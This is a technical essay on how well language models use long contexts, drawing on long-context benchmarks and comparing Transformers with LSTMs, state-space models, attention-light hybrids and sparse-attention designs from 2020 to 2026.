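*Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, showed that where a fact appears in the context can matter as much as whether it appears at all. They gave models a question and 20 short documents, one of which contained the answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when that document came first, 63.2% when it came last and 53.8% when it was tenth. It scored 56.1% with no documents at all, so including the right document in tenth place gave no net benefit. These scores are now dated,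 but they showed that a model may not use all parts of a text equally, even when the whole text fits in its window.

Researchers at Nvidia released RULER in 2024 because many models had nearly perfect scores on the simplest needle tests. RULER has thirteen artificial tasks, including finding several hidden items, listing the most frequent words and following a chain of variable assignments. All 17 models in the original study had advertised context lengths of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half performed satisfactorily at 32,000.

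NoLiMa, a test from 2025, also hides a single fact in a long text, but the question doesn't share the fact's wording. The text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks who has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. At 32,000 tokens, most of the models tested scored less than half their short-text scores, while GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

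A planted sentence is easy to find when it shares words with the question, because an attention head can match the two directly. It also usually stands out from the surrounding text. When the sentence and question share no words, the model needs outside knowledge to connect them before it can search.

Combining scattered facts is harder still, partly because errors accumulate. If a model finds each fact with a probability of 0.95, and the chances are independent, it finds all of ten facts only 60% of the time and all of 32 only 19% of the time. The model may also have to find the facts in a particular order. Suppose the text says at different points that $x$ is 7, that $y$ equals $x$ and that $z$ equals $y$. A question about $z$ doesn't mention $x$ or $y$, so the model has to find the link from $z$ to $y$ before it can look for the link from $y$ to $x$. Each step needs either more layers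 or intermediate text. When a question is about a whole document, such as which topic it discusses most, the model has no single place to attend to, and any one passage can get only a small share of the attention.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) build this difference into *LongBench Pro*, a test that uses real documents in English and Chinese. Its 1,500 questions cover texts of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. "Partial" tasks, such as finding where a text breaks one particular rule, depend on a limited part of the text. "Full" tasks, such as putting all the events of a document in order or finding every contradiction in it, require evidence from many places.

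In tests of 46 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, effective context was usually shorter than developers advertised. The gap was smaller for stronger models. Training for long context helped more than making a model larger, which suggests that the window's limits depend at least partly on what models have learned. Letting models reason in text before answering also helped, but mainly for models trained on such reasoning.

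LongBench Pro's difficulty ratings call for some caution. Chen and colleagues had five strong models draft the questions, which human experts then checked, and classed a question as "extreme" if at most one of the same five models could answer it. Those models' low scores on the hardest questions therefore follow from how the questions were classed. The benchmark's answers appear sound, since 97.3% of the 300 checked were fully correct.

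### Predictions from the last 96 tokens

Question-answering tests are designed to require distant text. In *Short-Context Dominance* (2025), Vakilian, Wang and colleagues measured how often a model needs distant text to predict ordinary writing. They sampled points in six kinds of documents, including news articles, government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. At each point, they gave a language model only the previous 32 tokens, then gradually more, until it gave the actual next token a clearly higher probability than any other. In 75–80% of cases, the model needed no more than the previous 96 tokens, even in documents of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens.

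Each time the required context doubled, cases became about four to six times as rare in the shorter documents and about three to four times as rare in the longer ones. Distant dependencies were therefore more common in long documents, but they were still a small minority.

The 75–80% figure applies only to tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently from the full text. Vakilian and colleagues chose these to avoid confusing a shortage of context with a weakness of the model, but this excludes every case where distant text contained the answer and the model failed to use it. The three models had 7 or 8 billion weights, and a larger one might have used distant text that these did not. The method also ignores improvements after the first success. If the right token has a probability of 0.5 with 32 tokens of context and 0.95 with 5,000, the token still counts as needing only 32.

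Vakilian and colleagues addressed part of this with a second measure, which doesn't depend on the correct token. It is the length of the shortest context that gives nearly the same next-token probabilities as the full text. Short contexts were still common, but the lengths were more evenly spread. Under a strict definition of "nearly the same", some predictions needed almost the whole text, though mostly in shorter documents. Distant text thus often shifts a model's probabilities without changing its first choice.

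Average perplexity is a poor measure of how well a model uses distant text. Suppose that one token in 100 depends on something thousands of tokens back, and that a model which finds it raises the token's probability from 0.01 to 0.90. The loss on that token falls by 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.045, which would lower perplexity from 20.0 to about 19.1. A model could therefore miss every long-range dependency in a book and score less than a point worse, even though its failures would be obvious to a reader who asked about the plot.

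Sun and colleagues compared the Routing Transformer with a version that had only local attention. The Routing Transformer had lower perplexity, but its lead was about the same with short contexts as with long ones, so much of it must have come from better use of nearby text. Lower perplexity on long documents is therefore evidence of better long-range prediction only if the advantage grows with context length.

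Training has the same imbalance, since most training predictions depend on nearby words. Vakilian and colleagues suspected that this biases models towards words that fit the last sentence or two. They compared a model's predictions from the last 32 tokens with its predictions from the full text, and where the two differed a lot, they raised the probabilities of tokens that the full text made more likely. This improved answers to questions about long texts without retraining, so the models had already been extracting relevant information from distant text, but it had too little influence on their output.

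### Splitting long tasks into short contexts

Belcak and colleagues argued in November 2026 that if most predictions need little context, a system might do without long windows. Their main reason was cost. On the models they measured, generating a token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000.

They tested the idea with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on multi-step tasks such as fixing software bugs. Normally every command and its result stay in the context. In the test, once the context passed a set length, the model summarized its progress and continued in a new context that began with the task and the summary. Across six benchmarks and limits from 8,000 to 48,000 tokens, accuracy changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 points for Opus 4.5 and between −3.3 and +4.4 points for GPT-5.6 Sol.

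They then went further and made the model start afresh after every single action, on two of the benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | Full history (%) | Summary after each action (%) | Longest context, full history (median) | Longest context, summaries (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0 | 70.2 | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench | 47.2 | 51.8 | 27,000 | 9,000 |
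| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4 | 82.4 | 18,000 | 7,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 87.6 | 84.3 | 17,000 | 8,000 |

The medians weaken the argument somewhat. Half of GPT-5.6 Sol's software tasks stayed within 18,000 tokens even with the full history, which Belcak and colleagues themselves would call short. Those tasks can't show whether a model could do without 200,000 tokens. Terminal-Bench also has only 89 tasks, so GPT-5.6 Sol's drop of 3.3 points amounts to three tasks. Still, a few runs reached 130,000 tokens or more with the full history, and the summaries kept every context below 40,000 without a collapse in accuracy.

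Belcak and colleagues saved long documents as files and let the models search them with command-line tools, instead of placing the documents in the context. On seven benchmarks, this changed Opus 4.5's score by between −0.4 and +40.0 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by between +1.0 and +30.9. Since scores can't exceed 100%, GPT-5.6 Sol must have scored below 70% on at least one benchmark when it received the documents directly. Newer models have since appeared, but in 2026 a million-token window evidently didn't ensure that a model used the text in it well.

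The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context length, however, because the model with files also had tools, and a short program can count words or find a phrase without the errors that attention makes. The RULER tasks also ran at 256,000 and 500,000 tokens, while Opus 4.5's window holds 200,000, so its gains there may simply reflect that the full text didn't fit. A fairer test would give the tools to both versions and use only documents that fit.

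Belcak and colleagues also describe a task on which summaries must eventually fail. A program reports a long series of coin tosses, and the model later has to give the result of one of them. No summary of limited length can preserve every result, and nothing indicates in advance which one will matter. Their remedy is to keep the full record in a file and let the model look up the toss. That works when the question specifies what to look up, as it does here. It is less clear that it works when a detail matters only because of another detail far away, as when two clauses of a contract contradict each other. A model reading in pieces would have to record the first clause before anything showed that it mattered, or reread the contract for each clause it checks.

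Even where splitting works, the model still needs attention over a fair distance. The "short" contexts in these experiments were mostly between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens, many times the 2,000 at which the Routing Transformer's perplexity levelled off in 2021. Within that range, the model still has to link a command to its result or a question to a passage. Beyond it, the model makes these links through written notes and file searches.

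## Language models with little or no attention, 2020–2026

GPT, BERT and most of their successors were Transformers, so researchers have to compare the Transformer with other architectures to find out which of its properties made it work so well outside translation. Since 2020, they have trained larger LSTMs, pre-trained models without self-attention, and built recurrent networks that train in parallel. The best of these models predict ordinary text about as well as a Transformer but have trouble reproducing exact details from earlier in the text. Many developers now combine recurrent layers with a smaller number of attention layers.

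### Four explanations of transfer

There are four main explanations of why a translation model became the standard language model, and each makes a prediction about rival designs.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Parallel training: Transformers use GPUs well and so could learn from more text | Any design that trains in parallel should do as well, and an LSTM should match a Transformer given the same number of arithmetic operations |
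| Direct access: each position can draw on every earlier token | Rivals should fall behind late in a text and on tasks that need an exact earlier detail |
| A common format: one type of layer fits any task written as a sequence | Any sequence model should transfer about equally well |
| The other parts: depth, normalisation and feed-forward layers matter more than attention | Replacing self-attention with something simpler should cost little |

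More than one of these explanations can be true. The translation experiments with matched components suggested that most of the Transformer's advantage came from parts other than self-attention, and GPT's comparison with a one-layer LSTM was too uneven to distinguish between the explanations.

### LSTMs and Transformers at the same size

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained LSTMs and decoder-only Transformers on the same web text, with contexts of 1,024 tokens. They compared models with the same number of weights, not counting embeddings. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the Transformers did, but predicted later tokens less well. The LSTMs' predictions stopped improving within about 100 tokens, while the Transformers' kept improving through the whole context.

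Direct access would produce this pattern. The other explanations fit it less well, because the LSTMs were trained on the same text, and a general weakness in their layers should have worsened predictions of early tokens too.

The Transformers' loss fell roughly as a power of the token's position in the context, and larger models gained more from added context. During training, the models learned short-range patterns before longer-range ones. Training on long contexts also had a small drawback. On the first few tokens, even modest models trained on eight-token contexts did better than the largest models trained on 1,024-token contexts, because the short-context models could use all their capacity to predict those tokens.

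Kaplan and colleagues also found that a Transformer's shape hardly affected its loss when its number of weights stayed the same. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 had a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 layers of width 1,600. Depth beyond the first few layers is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the Transformer's success.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much more computation an LSTM needs than a modern Transformer to reach the same loss. The ratio rose from 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 (a perplexity of about 200) to 29 at a loss of 4.4 (a perplexity of about 81). At the computing budgets of 2017, it was about 77. Extrapolated to the budgets of 2023, it was 352 even for a Transformer without the later improvements.

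Parallel training can't explain these figures, because they count arithmetic operations, not hours. An LSTM would need the extra operations even if it kept every GPU fully busy. In practice, the Transformer needed fewer operations and also trained in parallel.

The extrapolation to 2023 is long, however, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights. The LSTMs also had a single layer. Gundlach and colleagues got worse results with two, but they noted that researchers have published little on how to scale LSTMs and that better settings might narrow the gap.

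They also tested an older style of Transformer, without later changes to the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. It needed more computation than the modern version but improved with scale at almost the same rate, so those changes don't explain why the gap with LSTMs widens. Both Transformers still had the residual connections and feed-forward layers of 2017, which the LSTM lacked, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of self-attention.

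### Pre-training without self-attention

Yi Tay and colleagues at Google ran a more direct test in *Synthesizer* (2020), replacing self-attention and keeping the rest of the Transformer. In one version, each position combined the other positions using learned weights that were the same for every text. This version scored 27.3 BLEU on English-to-German translation, compared with 27.7 for an ordinary Transformer. But when the team pre-trained the same design in the style of T5, it scored 75.1 on GLUE, compared with 83.5 for T5.

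They attributed the drop to tasks with two sentences. T5 joins the sentences into one sequence, so self-attention has to compare them, which a mixture that ignores the words can't do. The translation model needed content-based self-attention less.

*FNet* (2021), by James Lee-Thorp and colleagues, replaced self-attention in BERT with a Fourier transform, which blends all positions and has no weights to learn. The model trained 80% faster than BERT on GPUs with 512-token inputs. The table gives scores on three GLUE tasks and the average over all of them.

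| Task | Input | BERT-base | FNet-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment | One sentence | 93 | 95 |
| QNLI, does the sentence answer the question? | Question and sentence | 91 | 80 |
| MNLI, entailment | Two sentences | 84 | 72 |
| GLUE average | – | 83.3 | 76.7 |

FNet matched BERT on sentiment but scored 11 or 12 points lower on the two tasks that involve comparing texts. Restoring self-attention in two layers raised its average score to 97% of BERT's.

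Convolutions gave a similar result. In *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?* (2021), Tay and colleagues pre-trained convolutional models to fill gaps in text, as T5 does. The models matched or beat Transformers on most of eight tasks, including detecting toxic comments, rating film reviews and sorting news articles by topic. But they scored only about 75% on MNLI, compared with 84% for the Transformer, and about 70% on SQuAD, compared with 90%. Adding one layer of cross-attention between the two sentences in each MNLI example raised the MNLI score to about 83%.

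So the other parts of the Transformer, together with pre-training, are enough for many tasks with a single short text. The common format isn't a fully independent explanation, because GPT and BERT could treat a pair of sentences as one sequence thanks to self-attention, which compares any two words in it. The format alone doesn't help much with a layer that can't make these comparisons.

Something other than attention can serve as the missing layer, however. *Pretraining Without Attention* (Junxiong Wang and colleagues, 2022) presented BiGS, a model that matched BERT's average score on GLUE. BiGS carries a state through the text in both directions, using fixed rules for what to keep. It then multiplies the results element by element with other vectors computed from the text, so that words from different places can affect one another's contribution. Without this step, called gating, the model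 did considerably worse. GLUE's texts are short, so the result doesn't show whether a state can replace attention over thousands of tokens.

### Recurrent models that train in parallel

BiGS belongs to a family called state-space models. The best-known member is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023. Like an LSTM, it reads a text in order and summarises it in a state of fixed size. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, give a formula for the core of its successor, Mamba-2, that is equivalent to

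$$M_t = a_t M_{t-1} + u_t b_t^{\top}, \qquad r_t = M_t c_t$$

The state $M_t$ is a matrix, $u_t$ is the content of the current token, and $r_t$ is the output. The vector $b_t$ determines where in the state the model writes this content, and $c_t$ determines where it reads. The number $a_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state remains. Mamba-2 computes all of these from the current token. Starting from an empty state, the output is

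$$r_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} (c_t\cdot b_i)\,\Big(\prod_{j=i+1}^{t} a_j\Big)\,u_i$$

This closely resembles attention, with $c_t$ as the query, $b_i$ as the key and $u_i$ as the value. But there is no softmax, so the model can add each token to a single matrix and then discard the token. The product of the $a_j$ makes older tokens fade. If every $a_j$ is 0.99, a token keeps 37% of its strength after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. The model can set $a_j$ very close to 1 when it needs to retain earlier tokens.

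An LSTM computes its gates from its previous state, so it has to wait for each step to finish. In Mamba-2, $a_t$ and $b_t$ depend only on the layer's input, so it can merge two steps before it knows the starting state:

$$M_2 = a_2a_1M_0 + \left(a_2\,u_1b_1^{\top} + u_2b_2^{\top}\right)$$

A GPU can merge all neighbouring pairs of steps at once, then pairs of pairs, and so on. A text of 1,024 tokens therefore takes ten rounds of merging instead of 1,024 steps.

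xLSTM (2024), from a group led by the LSTM's co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter, makes a similar change. One of its two types of layer replaces the LSTM's memory vector with a matrix and no longer computes its gates from the previous output, so it too can train in parallel.

These designs lack some of the theoretical power of recurrence. William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that models like Mamba have much the same formal limits as Transformers, including on the cup-swapping problem.

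Another popular design, Gated DeltaNet, corrects its memory instead of only adding to it. The Qwen Team (2026), in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, write its update as

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t\left(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}^{\top}k_t\right)^{\top}$$

The bracket compares the new value $v_t$ with the value already stored under the key $k_t$, and the model writes only the difference. Suppose the state holds the value 5 under some key, the model forgets nothing, and the text now gives the value 7 for the same key. A memory that only adds would return 12. With $\beta_t$ equal to 1, Gated DeltaNet adds 2 and returns 7. Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses a separate forgetting rate for each dimension of the key, while Gated DeltaNet applies one rate to the whole memory (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026).

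The new recurrent models predict text far better than the LSTM results would suggest. Gu and Dao reported that a Mamba model with 3 billion weights did as well as Transformers twice its size. Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia made a better-controlled comparison in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024). They trained models with 8 billion weights on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure Mamba models matched or beat the Transformer on many standard tests, but fell behind on tests that required copying from the prompt, learning from examples in it, or reasoning over long texts.

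Much of the Transformer's lead of hundreds of times over LSTMs must therefore come not from attention but from features it shares with Mamba and the LSTM lacked, such as parallel training, many layers with residual connections, or room for much more information at each layer. But parallel training alone isn't enough to replace the Transformer, since Mamba also trains in parallel and still falls behind on copying.

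### What a fixed-size state can hold

A simple counting argument shows why copying is hard for these models. A state of $b$ bits can take at most $2^b$ different values. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^n$ possible texts of $n$ tokens. If $V^n$ is greater than $2^b$, at least two texts must lead to the same state. The model will then continue both in the same way, so it can't copy both correctly. It can copy every text of length $n$ only if

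$$n \le \frac{b}{\log_2 V}$$

*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) notes that one head of linear attention, a family that includes Gated DeltaNet, is a recurrent network with a state of $d^2+d$ numbers. For $d = 128$, that is 16,512 numbers, or about 264,000 bits at 16 bits each. Each token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so one head can hold at most about 16,900 arbitrary tokens.

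A large model may have a thousand such heads, so by this count it could store millions of tokens. The practical limit is much lower, because stored items interfere with one another. Suppose a memory that only adds has stored values $v_i$ under keys $k_i$ of length 1. Reading with the key $k_j$ returns

$$v_j + \sum_{i\neq j}(k_i\cdot k_j)\,v_i$$

The second term is zero only if the keys are all at right angles to one another, and a 128-dimensional space can hold only 128 such keys. Random keys overlap by about 0.09 on average. The interference is about a quarter as large as the correct value with 10 stored pairs, and nearly three times as large with 1,000. Gated DeltaNet's corrections reduce the interference but can't raise the 128-key limit.

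Attention avoids this by keeping a separate key and value for every token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. A hypothetical model with 32 layers might store eight keys and eight values per token in each layer, each made up of 128 two-byte numbers. That takes 131 kilobytes per token, or 131 gigabytes for a million tokens. If each layer instead had 32 recurrent heads, each with a state of 128 by 128 numbers, the whole state would take 34 megabytes for a text of any length, which is as much as attention uses for 256 tokens.

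### Experiments on copying and recall

In *Repeat After Me* (2024), Samy Jelassi and colleagues compared how well Transformers and models with a fixed-size state copy text. They proved that a small two-layer Transformer can copy strings whose length is exponential in its size. It finds the last few tokens it wrote in the original string and attends to the token that follows them, which is close to what an induction head does. A model with a fixed-size state can't copy strings longer than its state can hold.

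The Transformers needed far fewer training examples than Mamba to learn to copy strings of up to 300 tokens, and an LSTM didn't learn the task at all in the same number of examples. The strings would have fitted easily into Mamba's state, so capacity can't explain why it needed more examples. Learning to store a text in a state and then reproduce it is evidently harder than learning to look the text up.

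Jelassi and colleagues then tested ordinary pre-trained models by giving them a phone book and asking for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a Transformer with 410 million weights did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Both were pre-trained on the same collection of text, so missing data is unlikely to explain why the larger model did worse.

Simran Arora and colleagues measured how much this matters for ordinary text in *Zoology* (2023). They pre-trained 17 models, some with attention and some with gated convolutions, which combine gating with very long convolutions. The best convolutional models had perplexities up to 2.1 points higher than the attention models. To find the source of the difference, Arora and colleagues singled out tokens that complete a word pair seen earlier in the text, such as the second "Matata" in a passage that mentions "Hakuna Matata" twice.

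Only about 6% of tokens were of this kind, but they accounted for 82% of the gap. On these tokens, a 70-million-weight model with attention beat a 1.4-billion-weight convolutional model. This is the clearest support for direct access, because it shows that the Transformer's advantage is mostly in predictions where looking back helps. It also means that a model without attention can predict the other 94% of tokens nearly as well as a Transformer.

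These models lack exact recall of many details, which attention provides at any distance within its window. The details need not be far back. A phone book of 70 entries takes up perhaps a thousand tokens, and a repeated name may be only a few sentences away.

### How much attention a hybrid needs

If only some predictions need exact recall, perhaps only some layers need attention. Researchers have tested this with hybrid models, which mix attention layers with recurrent ones. At Nvidia, Waleffe and colleagues built a hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers and four attention layers, plus the usual feed-forward layers. It beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points, and they predicted that it would generate text up to eight times as fast.

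*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) varied the proportion of attention layers in several recurrent designs. The average score on general language tests stayed mostly between 0.55 and 0.57, but recall changed a great deal. On RULER, the long-context test, models without attention scored between about 0.1 and 0.35, and a full Transformer scored about 0.42. With one attention layer for every three recurrent ones, most designs came close to the Transformer or passed it.

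Moonshot AI found the same proportion best when it designed Kimi Linear, a hybrid from 2025. *What Broke & Why* (2026) summarises its test:

| Recurrent layers per attention layer | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 (attention only) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |

The differences are small, and perplexity predicts recall poorly. The main reason to use three recurrent layers per attention layer is to save memory. A one-to-one ratio would double the number of layers that store keys and values, with no gain in perplexity. In the imaginary model above, using attention in a quarter of the layers instead of all of them cuts the memory for a million tokens from 131 gigabytes to 33.

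*What Broke & Why* also reports that removing the recurrent layers from a hybrid multiplied its perplexity by more than 35,000, while removing the attention layers multiplied it by 82. The paper presents this as evidence that the recurrent layers do most of the language modelling. That may be right, but the figures exaggerate their share. Deleting any large part of a trained network gives the remaining layers inputs they weren't trained on, and hybrids usually have many more recurrent layers to remove.

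Training each design separately avoids that problem. Alibaba's Qwen Team trained three models with 25 billion weights on 480 billion tokens. One used attention over the whole text in every layer, and the other two used it in one layer out of four. In the remaining layers, one of these two used Gated DeltaNet and the other used sliding-window attention, which covers only the latest 128 tokens.

| Design | MMLU (knowledge) | MATH | EvalPlus (code) | Average of nine tests |
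|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 62.65 | 49.40 | 51.01 | 49.87 |
| Sliding-window hybrid | 66.30 | 45.48 | 52.12 | 51.15 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 66.26 | 53.98 | 49.71 | 53.81 |

The model with the most attention had the lowest average, nearly four points behind the Gated DeltaNet hybrid. Removing three quarters of the full-attention layers did no harm on these tests and may have helped, which is evidence against the idea that more direct access always makes a better model. The Qwen Team cautioned that the results don't isolate which component caused the improvement. The nine tests also consist mostly of short questions, so they are a poor measure of performance on long texts, where the team considered the remaining attention layers particularly important.

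### MiniMax's return to full attention

Short tests misled at least one developer, the Chinese company MiniMax. In 2025 it released two hybrid models, Text-01 and M1, with seven layers of a recurrent design called Lightning Attention for every layer of ordinary attention. It went back to full attention in every layer for M2, the next model in the series.

MiniMax's team explained the decision in a blog post. The hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks the team used for Text-01, such as MMLU and MATH. At larger scale, the team found clear weaknesses in complex reasoning with several dependent steps. Such weaknesses were hard to find early because the harder tests that reveal them take much more computation to run.

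The other reasons were practical. Recurrent layers were harder to run efficiently on existing hardware and more sensitive to low-precision numbers. The software for reusing stored computation between requests, and for drafting several tokens at once, had been developed around full attention, so the hybrid's theoretical savings were hard to realise.

MiniMax's experience shows that a model can lose something important that standard tests miss. It also supports a version of the parallel-training explanation, in which the Transformer benefits from the hardware and software that engineers have built for it. It doesn't prove that hybrids can't reason well, because MiniMax's models had attention in only one layer out of eight, half the share that Moonshot and Qwen settled on, and used an older recurrent design without Gated DeltaNet's corrections.

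### Sparse attention

Another way to reduce computation is to keep every token but attend to only a few of them. DeepSeek's V3.2 model, from 2025, has a small network called an indexer that gives each earlier token a rough score. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is 1.6% of a 128,000-token text. Unlike a recurrent state, this leaves every token available, but the model can miss a relevant token if the indexer scores it too low.

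The indexer still has to score every earlier token, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. Qwen Sparse Attention reduces this by averaging the indexer's keys over small blocks of neighbouring tokens and scoring the blocks. With blocks of 16, for example, the indexer would compute a sixteenth as many scores. The Qwen Team found that, at a million tokens, the attention operation ran 7.6 times as fast as full attention when processing the prompt and 4.9 times as fast when generating text.

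*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a design that also compresses the stored text. Some layers merge the keys and values of every few tokens into one entry. For each new token, these layers select a limited number of entries and add a small window of recent tokens in full. Other layers compress the text much more heavily. Alternating the two kinds of layer made contexts of a million tokens practical. Some detail is lost, because an entry that stands for several tokens can't preserve each of them exactly.

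### Open-weight models in late 2026

Tan and colleagues compared eleven of the strongest open-weight models as of September 2026. The table includes nine of them and three earlier models for comparison. Its shares count only layers that carry information between tokens, not feed-forward layers. "Restricted" attention includes sliding windows, sparse selection and DeepSeek's compressed entries.

| Model | Recurrent (%) | Restricted attention (%) | Full attention (%) |
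|---|---|---|---|
| *2025* | | | |
| Nemotron-H 8B (Nvidia) | 86 | 0 | 14 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 87.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| *2026* | | | |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0 | 95 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 0 | 86 | 14 |
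| K2-Horizon | 0 | 0 | 100 |

All eleven models use attention, but only K2-Horizon uses full attention in every layer, so most developers no longer consider that necessary. Five of the models use recurrent layers and keep some form of attention in about a quarter of their layers. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) also reports a median share of one quarter in seven models from 2026.

Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights and a context window of a million tokens, is evidence that the hybrid design works at very large scale. MiniMax changed its design again with M3, which has full attention in 3 layers and sparse attention in the other 57. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that departs further from the standard decoder, with 40 layers split evenly between an encoder and a decoder. Unlike the encoder in the 2017 Transformer, this one has a causal mask.

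Tan and colleagues point out that the strength of these models doesn't show which design is best, because the models also differ in size, data and training. But hybrids have become more common in their wider survey. Nine of its 27 model releases from 2026 combine recurrent layers with attention, compared with none of the six from 2022 and 2023. Smaller models are adopting this design too. On 1 December 2026, Local Model Watch's *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026) reported the release of Olmicro, a family of small open hybrids from the Allen Institute for AI that use Gated DeltaNet.
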